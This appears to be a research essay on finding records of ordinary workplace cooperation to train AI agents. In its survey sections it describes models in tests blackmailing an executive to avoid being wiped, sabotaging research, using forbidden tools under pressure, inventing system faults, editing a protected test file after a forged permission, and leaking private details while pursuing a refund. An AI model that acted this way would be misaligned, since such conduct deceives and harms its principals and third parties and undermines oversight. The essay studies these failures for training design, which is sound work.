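# Finding records of routine, uneventful cooperation to train AI agents on

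## Why routine cooperation is scarce in the text that models learn from

An AI agent is a language model with tools. It can read a mailbox, open files, send messages and run programs on somebody's behalf, and it may work for hours unsupervised. Because it works among people who have their own work to do, it will sooner or later meet friction. Friction here means anything ordinary that stands between an agent and its task, such as a delay, a refusal, missing access, an unclear instruction, a disagreement or someone else's mistake. Office workers deal with friction all day, mostly well. Routine cooperation means people doing their part in shared work in a way nobody would think worth retelling. A developer who wants agents to behave like that could collect records of it and train on them, but it is worth asking first how much of it is already in the text that models learn from.

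Suppose an analyst asks a colleague in accounts for the supplier file on Monday, and the colleague replies that it will be ready on Thursday. The analyst works on something else, receives the file on Thursday and writes back "thanks". This is a complete episode of cooperation, with a request, a delay, the analyst's response to the delay and an ending. A language model is unlikely to have read it, because the messages sit in two mailboxes on a company server and neither person has any reason to publish them. If the analyst had gone over the colleague's head or copied the file without permission, the dispute might have led to a grievance, an angry forum post or perhaps eventually an exhibit in a lawsuit.

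The text a model learns from matters because of how developers build the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) lists books, news articles, code and web-forum conversations among these documents. Good prediction requires some grasp of how people and characters behave, because the model has to predict what they do next. Some developers add midtraining, a late stage of the same general training that uses a smaller, chosen set of documents. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce example conversations or action sequences, and reinforcement learning, where the model makes attempts and a score determines which of them the training strengthens. The pretraining prior is the behaviour a model predicts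 for a character after pretraining alone.

### What people leave unwritten

In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme used the term reporting bias for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They worried about programs that mined text for common-sense facts and took frequent mention as a sign of truth. In roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Punctuality is the closest thing in these counts to routine cooperation, and "was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". The skew was larger in the output of a program that extracted general claims from books, news, encyclopaedia articles and blogs. It derived the claim that a person may be late 31,168 times, and that a person may be on time 14 times.

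For most of these phrases, nobody knows how often the event actually happens, but crashes are an exception. The United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in 2006, yet the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often. That is fewer than three mentions per motorcycle crash and about 7,300 per plane crash. These ratios are crude, because the web text also covers other countries and years, but they differ by a factor of more than two thousand, so even a large correction would leave a distortion.

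Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits. Speakers leave out what the listener can already assume, a rule Gordon and Van Durme take from the philosopher Paul Grice, and they prefer to say what will interest people. From this, Gordon and Van Durme hypothesize, among other things, that the more expected something is, the less likely anyone is to make it the point of a sentence, and that even unusual facts go unmentioned when they are trivial. The supplier file is both expected and trivial, so under either hypothesis people are unlikely to write about it.

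They also propose that the bias varies by genre. A newspaper wouldn't print "it will be ready on Thursday", but a colleague would write it to an analyst who needs to know. Work correspondence should therefore contain far more ordinary detail than published prose. This is an inference from their hypothesis, since their counts include no office mail.

Text also implies what is normal. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that they usually sleep daily. Similarly, a complaint about an unanswered email suggests that colleagues generally answer. A model could learn an office's norms from enough complaints, but it would learn much less about how people behave, meaning what messages they send while they wait for a reply and when they decide to send none.

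### What models make of skewed text

Researchers have mostly used colours to test whether skewed text produces a skewed model, because people can say what colour things really are. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared text and language models with crowdworkers' ratings of how often each of 521 common objects comes in each of eleven colours. "Green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books. Writers put a colour word before objects with one typical colour in under 6% of mentions, against 20% for objects that come in any colour. The models, all small by later standards, followed the text more closely than they followed the ratings. On single-colour objects, the best model named the right colour 42.9% of the time, slightly below the 43.9% achieved by counting phrases. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal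 and Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to shape, material and size, and found that larger models did no better.

That last finding did not hold for colour in much larger models. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. Given five worked examples, the largest GPT-3 model reached 82.3% on single-colour objects and the largest PaLM model 80.8%. As the models grew, their answers also stopped getting closer to the phrase counts, and PaLM's moved further away. So a large enough model can work out that bananas are yellow from text that mentions green ones more often. Liu and colleagues caution that longer passages may state the colour outright, in which case the larger models only have better memory, and they call it premature to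 generalise from colour to visual reasoning as a whole.

There is another reason to be cautious about applying these results to conduct. The test sentence began "It is known that most", followed by the object, so it explicitly prompted the models for the usual case. Without the worked examples, the two models' scores dropped to 71.2% and 53.0%. An agent halfway through a mailbox gets no such cue. It produces the next step without being asked what most colleagues would do, and it may or may not use what it knows about them.

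In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) took 1,215 pairs of short sentences and checked which sentence in each pair a model rated more probable. Five models almost always rated possible events above impossible ones, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher". They were less consistent, though still better than chance, at rating likely events above unlikely ones, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" above "The boy tutored the nanny". Misconduct at work, such as copying a file without permission, is also possible but rare in most offices. Kauf and colleagues name reporting bias as one of the obstacles to learning from text how likely events are. However, they tested isolated sentences, without a workplace setting or a preceding request, and the newest of their models dates from 2023. Current models are far more capable,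 and it would be surprising if they did not know that people who are told to wait until Thursday usually wait, so missing knowledge is probably not the main problem.

### Why stories need trouble

A model learns about behaviour from narratives as well as from isolated statements, and narratives are selective about the events they include. In *The Narrative Construction of Reality* (1991), the psychologist Jerome Bruner argues that not every sequence of events makes a story. Some happenings "do not warrant telling about", and an account of them strikes people as pointless. His example is a script, Roger Schank and Robert Abelson's term for the standard way of behaving in a familiar situation, such as a restaurant. Bruner argues that a story needs the script as background, but must be about how somebody broke the script to be worth telling.

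The supplier file follows a script from start to finish. A novelist would break the script by having the colleague in accounts hide something in the file. Bruner adds that such breaches are themselves conventional, with the betrayed wife and the fleeced innocent among the stock cases. Readers can tell from the opening of such a plot roughly where it is going, and training a system to predict continuations rewards it for learning the same thing.

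To show that a base model, one that has had only pretraining, has to keep track of what characters want, Marks and colleagues began a passage and had a base model finish it. In the finished passage, Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job. David wants the job himself, and he writes a lukewarm reference that leaves her little chance. The story follows the pattern that Bruner describes, though a single passage can't show how often base models end a request for a favour in betrayal.

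This theory of what makes a story is not based on any counts of texts, and it does not cover everything people narrate. Hyvärinen (2016), in *Expectations and Experientiality*, points to habitual, hypothetical and prospective narratives as kinds that depart from the breach model. An old clerk's recollection of how the post came round every morning, for example, is a narrative in which nothing goes wrong. Fiction also contains a good deal of routine in passing, since a script has to be established before a character can break it. These exceptions leave a weaker claim, that an office request is more likely to lead to trouble when it is the subject of a text than when someone makes it in an actual office.

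### How often people simply help

*Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) reports how often people signal a need for immediate help in everyday life. The researchers filmed speakers of eight languages on five continents, at home and around their villages, as they cooked, ate, did housework or talked. They set no task and mostly stayed away while the camera ran. In about 41 hours of film, with 363 people in it, they identified 1,100 moments when somebody signalled such a need, for example by asking for a knife or visibly struggling to reach a light switch. That is one every 2.3 minutes on average.

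Of these cases, 950 ended in one of three ways: people complied in 752 (79%), refused in 90, and ignored the signal in 108. The pattern held across the languages, although speakers of Murrinhpatha in northern Australia ignored requests more often than others did. It made no difference whether the people involved were relatives.

In most of the languages, people who complied usually did so without speaking, for example by just passing the knife. Nearly every refusal involved speech, and about three quarters came with a reason. A bare "no" was rare, with 6 cases in 90. A transcript would therefore include almost all of the refusals, usually with reasons, and miss most of the help, even if nobody chose what to leave out.

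Even the "thanks" in the supplier episode is less typical than it looks. *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude* (Floyd, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) used recordings from the same eight languages and found that people expressed appreciation after only 51 of 928 fulfilled requests, or 5.5%. English speakers did so after 14.5%. People helped by family or friends usually carry on with what they were doing. Someone who invents training examples would very likely include too many thank-yous.

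These figures do not transfer directly to offices. Rossi and colleagues deliberately left out service encounters and co-workers' meetings about work, and they studied favours that took little effort and could be done at once. Their scheme counts a reply such as "You can have it on Thursday" as neither compliance nor refusal. Written requests also behave differently from spoken ones, partly because the requester cannot see the other person start to comply. The study does establish a base rate for the simplest sort of cooperation, and that rate is high nearly everywhere the researchers looked. Email and chat archives could help to show whether the rate at work is similar, which is still an open question.

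### The fallback hypothesis

None of this would matter much if post-training reliably replaced what pretraining taught. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, think it failed to do so in one important case. The evidence comes from honeypot evaluations, which offer a model a tempting wrong action and record whether the model takes it. In the best-known scenario, the model runs as an email agent with a goal of serving American interests. It reads that a man named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. It can blackmail him or continue handling the email. Other scenarios tempt the model to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Models from several companies, including the Claude 4 family, sometimes took the wrong action.

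*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three explanations for Claude's misbehaviour in tests where it worked as an agent. Training meant to make the model well behaved might have rewarded the misbehaviour by accident, the misbehaviour might have spilled over from another part of training, such as skills training, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on its pretraining prior in unfamiliar scenes. The paper attributes the misbehaviour largely to the third. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of chat with a user, without tools. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, and so did extra documents and stories that changed only the prior. Further reinforcement learning did not bring the misbehaviour back, although it might have been expected to if the later training had been the cause.

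Their account of the fallback resembles Bruner's account of narrative. They suggest that the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues as an AI in such a story would. The blackmail scene has the elements of a drama, with a threat, a secret and a deadline.

In a test of this idea, Claude Sonnet 4 played an AI in a scene about sabotaging cancer research. The AI was sometimes called Claude and sometimes given another name, picked at random. Misbehaviour was significantly higher under the other names, though still quite high under the name Claude. The natural reading is that post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves, which partly protected against misbehaviour in a kind of scene the training had not covered, but protected less when the character was not Claude.

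That is decent evidence for a fallback of some kind, but weaker evidence about where the fallback behaviour comes from. Kutasov and colleagues think science fiction is the most likely source, but the name test would have had the same result if the model had learned its plotting from thrillers with human villains. The result might also have been the same if a foreign name simply made the scene look more like role-play. Marks and colleagues report a separate case that is evidence for fictional AIs in particular. The researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, saying that it must not reveal its secret goal, and left the goal blank. The model filled in paperclips. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is very hard to see what in post-training would have rewarded that answer. This is one heavily prompted case, though,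 and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account in terms of characters explains.

### A shortage of what?

The text that models learn from already includes a great deal of routine cooperation. Web forums hold many threads in which someone asks how to fix a printer, waits a day, gets an answer and says it worked. In public code review, programmers ask one another for changes and wait for approval. Routine cooperation could still be scarce in at least three senses, and each calls for a different remedy.

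The first possibility is that the text includes calm episodes but has more conflict relative to them than life does. Reporting bias makes this likely, and the filmed kitchens show how large the gap could be. But nobody in this literature has counted how many requests in a pretraining corpus end in help, refusal or an argument. The colour results also weaken the case that skewed proportions lead to skewed behaviour, at least for large models that get a clear cue.

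Format is another possible explanation. Forum threads and code reviews look nothing like an agent's input, which might contain a page of instructions, a list of tools and many unread emails. A model might learn patience thoroughly from one kind of document and still fail to show it in the other. Kutasov and colleagues took chat-based exercises from safety training, left the users' requests unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that were not useful for the task, along with longer and more varied instructions. Scores on the honeypot evaluations then improved faster, by a small but significant margin. Because the tools and instructions changed together, the gain can't be attributed to the tools alone. The experiment also tested only the format of safety training, so the format of pretraining text may or may not make a similar difference.

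The participants in forum threads and code reviews are mostly human. Until very recently, AIs did not do routine work such as waiting for a supplier file, and the AIs in older text come largely from fiction and from arguments about danger. If a model learns how to behave from what AIs do in the text it has read, many examples of patient humans may not help it much. The name test and the paperclips both fit this explanation. So does the benefit from stories about well-behaved AIs, though Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which property of the stories produced it.

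The scene alone does not determine the behaviour, because changing the AI's name shifts it. Format, including instructions, also has some effect. Existing evidence cannot yet distinguish the effect of a lack of calm AI characters from that of a lack of calm in general, because the name test replaced one AI with another and never with a human clerk.

A fairly cheap experiment would help separate these explanations. A base model would continue the same office scene with either a human clerk or an AI in it, and with either Kyle's affair in the mailbox or nothing worse than a file due on Thursday. The experimenters would then count how often each character schemes or waits. If the clerk waits and the AI schemes, the cause is the AI characters in the training text. If both scheme over the file, the problem is more general. If both wait when the scene is prose but the model misbehaves when the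 same scene is presented as a mailbox with tools, format is the better explanation. The file version matters most because the honeypot results all come from scenes that offer an opportunity for a crime, and it is an extrapolation to suppose that the same fallback operates when an agent merely has to wait.

The usefulness of records of human work depends on which problem needs fixing. If routine cooperation makes up too little of the training text, adding these records helps directly. If the text is in the wrong format, they help only after someone rewrites them as something an agent might see. If the problem is the AI characters in the text, the value of an archive of old office email, which contains no AI, depends on whether a model applies the example of patient people to itself.

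## Deciding which behaviour under friction the records should show

An archive of office mail includes messages from people who wait patiently and from people who lie about why a report is late, and a model trained on all of it would learn from both. A collector therefore has to decide what counts as a good response to friction before choosing any records. The collector can sensibly start with the failures of existing agents, because these show which responses need teaching. Much of the evidence of these failures comes from tests in which experimenters block the permitted way of doing a task and record what the agent does next.

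### When the permitted route fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool for the same job. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error that the agent could not fix, so only the forbidden one worked. Messages then increased the pressure in twelve steps, using one of six kinds per run: a deadline, financial loss, shrinking resources, a threat to the agent itself, an offer of more power, or signs that nobody was checking. The messages began as automated notices and later came from increasingly senior people, up to executives.

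Averaged over twelve models, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end of the twelve steps. The final figures ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked, the models answered more than 99% of the time that the tool was off limits, so ignorance of the rule does not explain why they used it. Giving the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name raised the average to 64.2%, even though the warnings stayed in place.

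Some of the rise under pressure may come from the agent having more turns, because it has at most 12 before the first pressure message and up to 156 in a full run. The test also gives an agent few ways to behave well. An agent could declare that it was giving up, but a more urgent message followed anyway. In an office, someone would tell the sender that the tool was down and ask who could repair it.

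The tasks in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) are closer to office work. In one, a traveller must reach Tokyo by 09:00, but company rules forbid flying and the fastest train arrives five hours too late. Jiang and Tang measured adherence as the share of applicable rules an agent kept at each step, averaged over the steps. They counted a goal as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to reach it, and they also counted a justified refusal as success when the task was impossible.

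When pressure rose from low to high, GPT-4o's adherence fell from 0.711 to 0.545 while its goal success rose from 0.609 to 0.690. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents sacrifice adherence for goal success. That fits GPT-4o, but only two of their five models improved in goal success. Gemini 2.5 Pro's adherence fell from 0.692 to 0.468 and its goal success from 0.663 to 0.585, which looks more like a general decline.

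GPT-4o also scored each agent's written reasoning from 0 to 5 for rationalising, which meant acknowledging a rule and then arguing for breaking it. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 1.6, and GPT-4o itself scored 4.6. In the Tokyo case, the agent checked every train and then decided to "book a flight as an exception". When the request was not urgent, the agent faced the same obstacle and reported that no permitted route existed. When GPT-4o was told to criticise its own plan first, its rationalising score rose slightly, to 4.8. A model's score for its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the Tokyo transcript is easy enough to judge without it.

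A companion paper, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), *Agentic Pressure*, reports the same results, so it is not a second confirmation. It adds a model in which pressure grows with the ratio of work remaining to resources left, multiplied by the urgency of the people asking. The agent then picks the action with the lowest loss:

loss = pressure × chance of failing + penalty for breaking a rule

If keeping the rule is certain to fail and breaking it is certain to succeed, breaking it wins as soon as pressure exceeds the penalty. Jiang and colleagues offer the equations as a conceptual sketch and do not estimate them from data. Still, the formula assumes that an honest "this can't be done" is as bad for the agent as any other failure. Records in which someone says this, and the manager accepts it and changes the plan, would give a model examples where that assumption is false.

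### Inventing an obstacle

A GPT-4o agent failed in a different way during a bank's test. When a user threatened it with disconnection, it answered with three made-up error messages, then resumed normal service once the user relented. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) calls this constraint-evasive fabrication, in which an agent that cannot satisfy all its rules invents an outside obstacle and presents it as fact.

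To study it, they gave banking agents a request that the rules blocked, then removed the honest ways to respond one at a time. While all of these were available, the agent fabricated nothing in 360 turns. After they removed the billing data and forbade the agent to step out of its role, it began to describe a slow hand-off between the customer record system and a billing module. Its instructions mentioned a customer records screen, but no billing module or hand-off. The agent fabricated details in six of eight 60-turn sessions, starting between turns 11 and 32. Supplying the correct billing figures early restored honest answers, but after three or more fabricated turns the agent ignored them. They ran each of these recovery tests only once.

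The evidence covers a single model, and by that stage the instructions also permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at this kind of evasion, so calling the behaviour spontaneous overstates the case. There was one exception at the lower of two pressure levels, where an agent playing a compliance officer did not fabricate because formal phrases such as "I am not authorised to comment" gave it an acceptable way to decline. This exception is useful to a collector because office correspondence contains many ordinary sentences for declining.

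### Newer models and teams

Newer models do better on forbidden actions, at least in one small experiment. Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, gave three of them software repairs that were impossible without editing a protected test file. With no further prompting, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all left the file alone. The wording of the prompt affected what they did instead. Fable referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs with detailed rules about the file, but in none of 7 runs with a shorter prompt that said to stop if a test was flawed. When Sol had unrestricted tools, a forged message granting permission led it to edit the file in 2 of 7 runs.

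An agent that respects a protected file may still not accept a refusal. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover a £350 train fare after the claim window had closed, and simulated people answered their messages. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about a private family illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Three of the six threatened court proceedings.

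Agents also ask too little when instructions are unclear. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or muddled three to five facts in each task and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated colleague. On database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of tasks with full information but 39.3% when it had to ask, and GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), by Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, the best model drew out only 65% of the requirements that a simulated client withheld until asked. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the gains carried over between programming and database work. They used reinforcement learning, so it remains open whether training on example records would have the same effect.

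Working in a group adds another way to fail. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was meant to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news without misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

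In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to diffusion of responsibility, though the link was weaker for the news task. Requiring programmers to report safety concerns to the manager did not reliably help. The best remedy was a written safety specification plus one agent responsible for the whole system and authorised to change any part of it. Escalation works only if someone has looked for the problem, and a programmer who sees only one module may never look.

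### Seven kinds of friction

The table lists seven kinds of friction with the ordinary good response to each. Escalating means taking the matter to someone with authority to decide it. Handing over means passing on the task with what is already known about it, and checking that the other person has taken it on.

| Friction | Ordinary good response | Response to keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Do other work, ask again once the promised time has passed, and warn anyone whose plans depend on the answer | Chasing every hour, or guessing the missing figures |
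| Refusal | Ask for the reason or an alternative, appeal once through the proper channel, then report the result | New excuses, or a widening circle of recipients |
| Missing access | Ask whoever grants it, and carry on with what is already open | Borrowed passwords and other workarounds |
| Unclear instruction | Look for the answer first, then ask one specific question | A confident guess, or a string of vague questions |
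| Disagreement | Object with reasons to the person who decides, then carry out the decision or openly decline | Silent compliance with something harmful, or quiet sabotage |
| A colleague's error | Show the owner the evidence, and hand over or agree who will fix it | Assuming that somebody else has noticed |
| A rule that blocks the goal | Say what cannot be done and why, offer what can, and escalate if an exception is possible | Breaking the rule with a justification, or inventing a fault |

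The experiments bear directly on the rows for blocked goals, refusals, unclear instructions and errors that nobody is responsible for fixing. None of them tests an agent that just has to wait a few days, or one that disagrees with a colleague about an ordinary decision. Those rows, and the column of good responses, rest on judgement about how offices work.

### A coding sheet for one episode

Coders need written definitions, and so does any program that later selects episodes. Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read every transcript and answer yes-or-no questions, with a verbatim quotation required for each "yes". Human coders can supply quotations in the same way. Srinivasan and colleagues also told the model in advance how each run had ended, but human coders should record the responses before they read the ending, because hindsight can make an ordinary delay look like neglect.

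This invented thread extends the supplier-file example. On Monday morning Dana, an analyst, writes to Ravi in accounts, "Could you send me the supplier file? I need it for Thursday's price comparison." Ravi replies, "It has bank details in it, so you can't have it as it stands. I can take those out, but not before Wednesday because of month end." Dana answers, "Wednesday is fine. I'll start with the contracts I have." At 17:20 on Wednesday she writes, "Any luck with the file? I can move the comparison to the afternoon if that helps." At 08:50 on Thursday Ravi sends it and writes, "Sorry, yesterday got away from me. Bank details removed." Dana then tells her manager, Helen, "The file came this morning, so you'll have the comparison at three instead of noon."

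The right-hand column below codes the thread, with the six messages numbered in order.

| Field | What the coder enters | Entry for this thread |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who wants what from whom, and by when | Dana wants the supplier file from Ravi before Thursday's comparison (1) |
| Decision-maker | Who can grant the request or change the deadline | Ravi for the file; Helen presumably for the deadline, which the thread does not confirm |
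| Friction | One or more of the seven kinds, with a quotation | Missing access: "you can't have it as it stands" (2). Waiting: "not before Wednesday" (2) |
| Responses | Ask, wait, do other permitted work, object, escalate, hand over, report that it cannot be done, refuse or stop | Wait and do other work: "I'll start with the contracts I have" (3). Ask again: "Any luck with the file?" (4) |
| Shortcut taken | Yes, no or cannot tell | No sign of one |
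| Reasons given | Supported, contradicted or impossible to check | "Month end" (2): impossible to check |
| Silence | Its length, and what later messages reveal about it | Monday to Wednesday: agreed. Wednesday evening to Thursday morning: overnight, then an apology (5) |
| People affected | Whether anyone told them | Yes: "you'll have the comparison at three" (6) |
| Ending | Done, partly done, refused, handed over, abandoned or unknown | Done, without the bank details; comparison three hours late |
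| Overall | Good, not good or cannot tell, for the person who met the friction | Good |

Ravi missed his own deadline, so a collector who wants examples of keeping promises would code his side separately. The collector uses the sheet to judge one person at a time because the model will eventually learn from one person's part.

### Measuring whether two coders agree

Two people should code the same sample independently. The share of episodes on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because coders who both answer "good" most of the time will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

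κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders give an overall judgement on 100 episodes, leaving out any that either marked "cannot tell".

| | Coder B: good | Coder B: not good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: good | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Coder A: not good | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 12 episodes, so p_o = 0.82. They would both say "good" by chance in 0.78 × 0.80 = 0.624 of cases and "not good" in 0.22 × 0.20 = 0.044, so p_e = 0.668. Kappa is then 0.152 / 0.332, or about 0.46. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so 82% agreement is fairly modest here. The same formula works for a field with more than two categories, with p_e as the sum of one product per category.

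Most of this material is probably good conduct, which can make kappa low even when coders nearly always agree. If two coders agreed on 90 good episodes and 2 bad ones, and disagreed on 8 others, of which each called 4 bad, they would agree 92% of the time but kappa would be only about 0.29. Collectors should therefore publish the table of the coders' ratings along with kappa, and include enough bad episodes in the trial sample to test whether coders can tell good conduct from bad. Calculating kappa for each field would also help. If it is low for "reasons given", that field needs a better definition and a fresh sample, since coders who have discussed the old sample no longer rate it independently. A high kappa shows only that the coders agree, and both may have believed the same lie.

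### Calls that the text does not settle

In some records, the person who complied should have objected. A manager writes, "Pay this one today, I'll sort out the second signature later," and the clerk replies, "Done." The exchange is quick and friendly, but an agent trained on it learns to skip a control when someone senior asks. Models already comply too readily to some extent. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. By contrast, a clerk who dislikes a report's layout but uses it anyway is cooperating. A workable test is whether the record shows a broken rule or harm to somebody outside the conversation. If it does, the episode should count as good only if it includes an objection. If the coder would need to know the company's rules to decide, they should mark the episode "cannot tell" and leave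 it out of the good examples.

A polite reply can still be obstructive. Rodríguez and colleagues found that the agents' invented excuses followed a pattern of acknowledging the request, blaming a particular system and promising that it would soon be fixed. An honest support worker writes much the same during a real outage, so coders cannot tell the two apart by wording alone. Rodríguez and colleagues accept the compliance agent's "this matter is under review" as an honest deflection, but it is honest only if somebody is reviewing the matter. Coders can look for something the requester can use, such as a date, a name or a reason that another record confirms. A third "we'll get back to you" with none of these is obstruction in effect, whatever the writer intended. Where system logs exist, coders should check claimed outages against them.

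Silence is even harder to code, because an unanswered email doesn't prove neglect. In the filmed households described earlier, people who helped usually did so without speaking, and in an office the answer may come by phone or as a file in a shared folder. Later messages sometimes show what happened. "Thanks for sorting that" suggests help outside the thread, while a second or third reminder suggests neglect. If there is no later evidence, the code should be "unknown". Dana's silence from Monday to Wednesday is different, because she and Ravi had agreed on the date. It is one of the most useful things in the thread, but a coder who reads only the messages could easily miss it.

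### How many smooth exchanges to keep

A record of someone asking for a file and getting it at once doesn't show how to handle friction. But a collection without such records would have its own reporting bias, because every request in it would run into trouble. An agent trained on it might ask for confirmation when nothing was unclear, or prepare an appeal before anyone had refused.

Trinh and colleagues' score penalises the first of these habits. It combines recall (the share of gaps an agent asks about) and precision (the share of its questions that address a real gap) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An agent that uncovers 80% of the gaps by asking fifty questions scores 14.5%, because only 8% of its questions address a real gap. Smooth episodes provide cases where the agent should ask no questions.

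No experiment has established the best proportion of smooth episodes, but one in five, or 250 for every 1,000 with friction, is a reasonable starting point. If offices resembled the filmed households, where 79% of the cases with a clear outcome ended in help, there would be about 3,800 smooth episodes for every 1,000 of refusal or neglect, and the collector would keep roughly one in fifteen of the smooth ones. The office figure could easily be different, partly because delays also count as friction. The smooth episodes should match the difficult ones in department and type of request, so that the model has to respond to the obstacle rather than the topic. The share of smooth episodes should go up if the trained agent asks needless questions, but adding more is unlikely to help if the agent ignores obstacles.

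## Public email, chat and issue-tracker archives

Few companies publish their correspondence, so the written records of work that a collector can obtain come mainly from firms that collapsed and from software projects that work in public. Company email covers more kinds of jobs but often doesn't show how a request ended. Software projects mostly discuss code, and many record the outcome of each request.

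### Mail from two defunct companies

Enron was an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after an accounting fraud. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission posted Enron employees' email on the web during an investigation. The Library of Congress's catalogue entry, *Enron email dataset* (2015), describes about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers. WAC Clearinghouse's *About the Corpus* dates them to 1998–2002. Several versions circulate, and those in EDRP's *Enron Email Datasets* range from about 200,000 messages to more than a million.

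Much of the difference is duplication. For *Introducing the Enron Corpus* (2004), Klimt and Yang removed computer-generated folders, many of them full of copies, which reduced the corpus from 619,446 messages to 200,399. They then grouped messages with the same subject words and the same correspondents into 30,091 threads. More than half of these have only two messages, and 14% have six or more. Even a long thread may not be a conversation. The longest consists of 1,124 nearly identical demands that Enron's chairman, Ken Lay, donate the proceeds of his share sales. In the supplier-file example, this grouping would also separate Dana's note to her manager from the rest of its thread, because the note went to someone new. Escalations and handovers usually go to someone new, so a collector has to look for them outside the thread.

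Klimt and Yang studied how people file their email and did not count requests, refusals or delays. Managers' email presumably contains many approvals and missed deadlines. But a senior manager can often overrule a refusal and an agent can't, so the subordinates' side of these exchanges is probably more useful to learn from. Attachments are missing, so nobody can check whether a message saying "here's the file" included one. The Library of Congress leaves users to decide whether their use is lawful. Models may also have memorised personal details from the collection.

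*Avocado Research Email Collection* (Oard, Webber and colleagues, 2015) contains emails and attachments from an information technology company, known by the pseudonym "Avocado", that operated from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. Most of its 279 accounts belonged to employees, and the rest were shared or system accounts, such as one for a conference room. The attachments make it possible to check some promises. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *Avocado Collection End User Agreement* allows research and technology development, but users may not publish any part of the mail, however short, or put work derived from it on a server that outsiders can reach. If a trained model counts as derived work, that rules out a public product. Avocado is therefore better suited to studying how colleagues handle delays, or to checking whether episodes from elsewhere look realistic, than to training a model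 for release.

Both firms failed, and their last months of mail probably contain more worry about money and jobs than an ordinary office's would.

### Standards and software by mailing list

The organisations that write internet standards do by public email much of what a company does in meetings. *HTTP Cookies*, a history of one such standard, explains that working groups at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) do most of their business on mailing lists that anyone can join and that must have a public archive. Somebody posts a draft, others criticise it, and revised drafts follow. Comparing the drafts partly shows which objections led to changes. *Temporal Network Analysis of Email Communication Patterns in a Long Standing Hierarchy* (2023) reports that participants agree in advance that their messages will be public, and that 86–90% of them are ordinary members with no role as chair.

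The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, has similar lists. The organisers of a 2005 search competition built a test collection that includes nearly 200,000 messages from these lists. One task was to find emails that argue for or against something. Wu, Oard and Soboroff studied this task in *An Exploratory Study of the W3C Mailing List Test Collection*. The same kind of search could help a collector find disagreements, but not learn how they ended. People join these lists to criticise drafts, so disagreement must be far more common there than in most offices.

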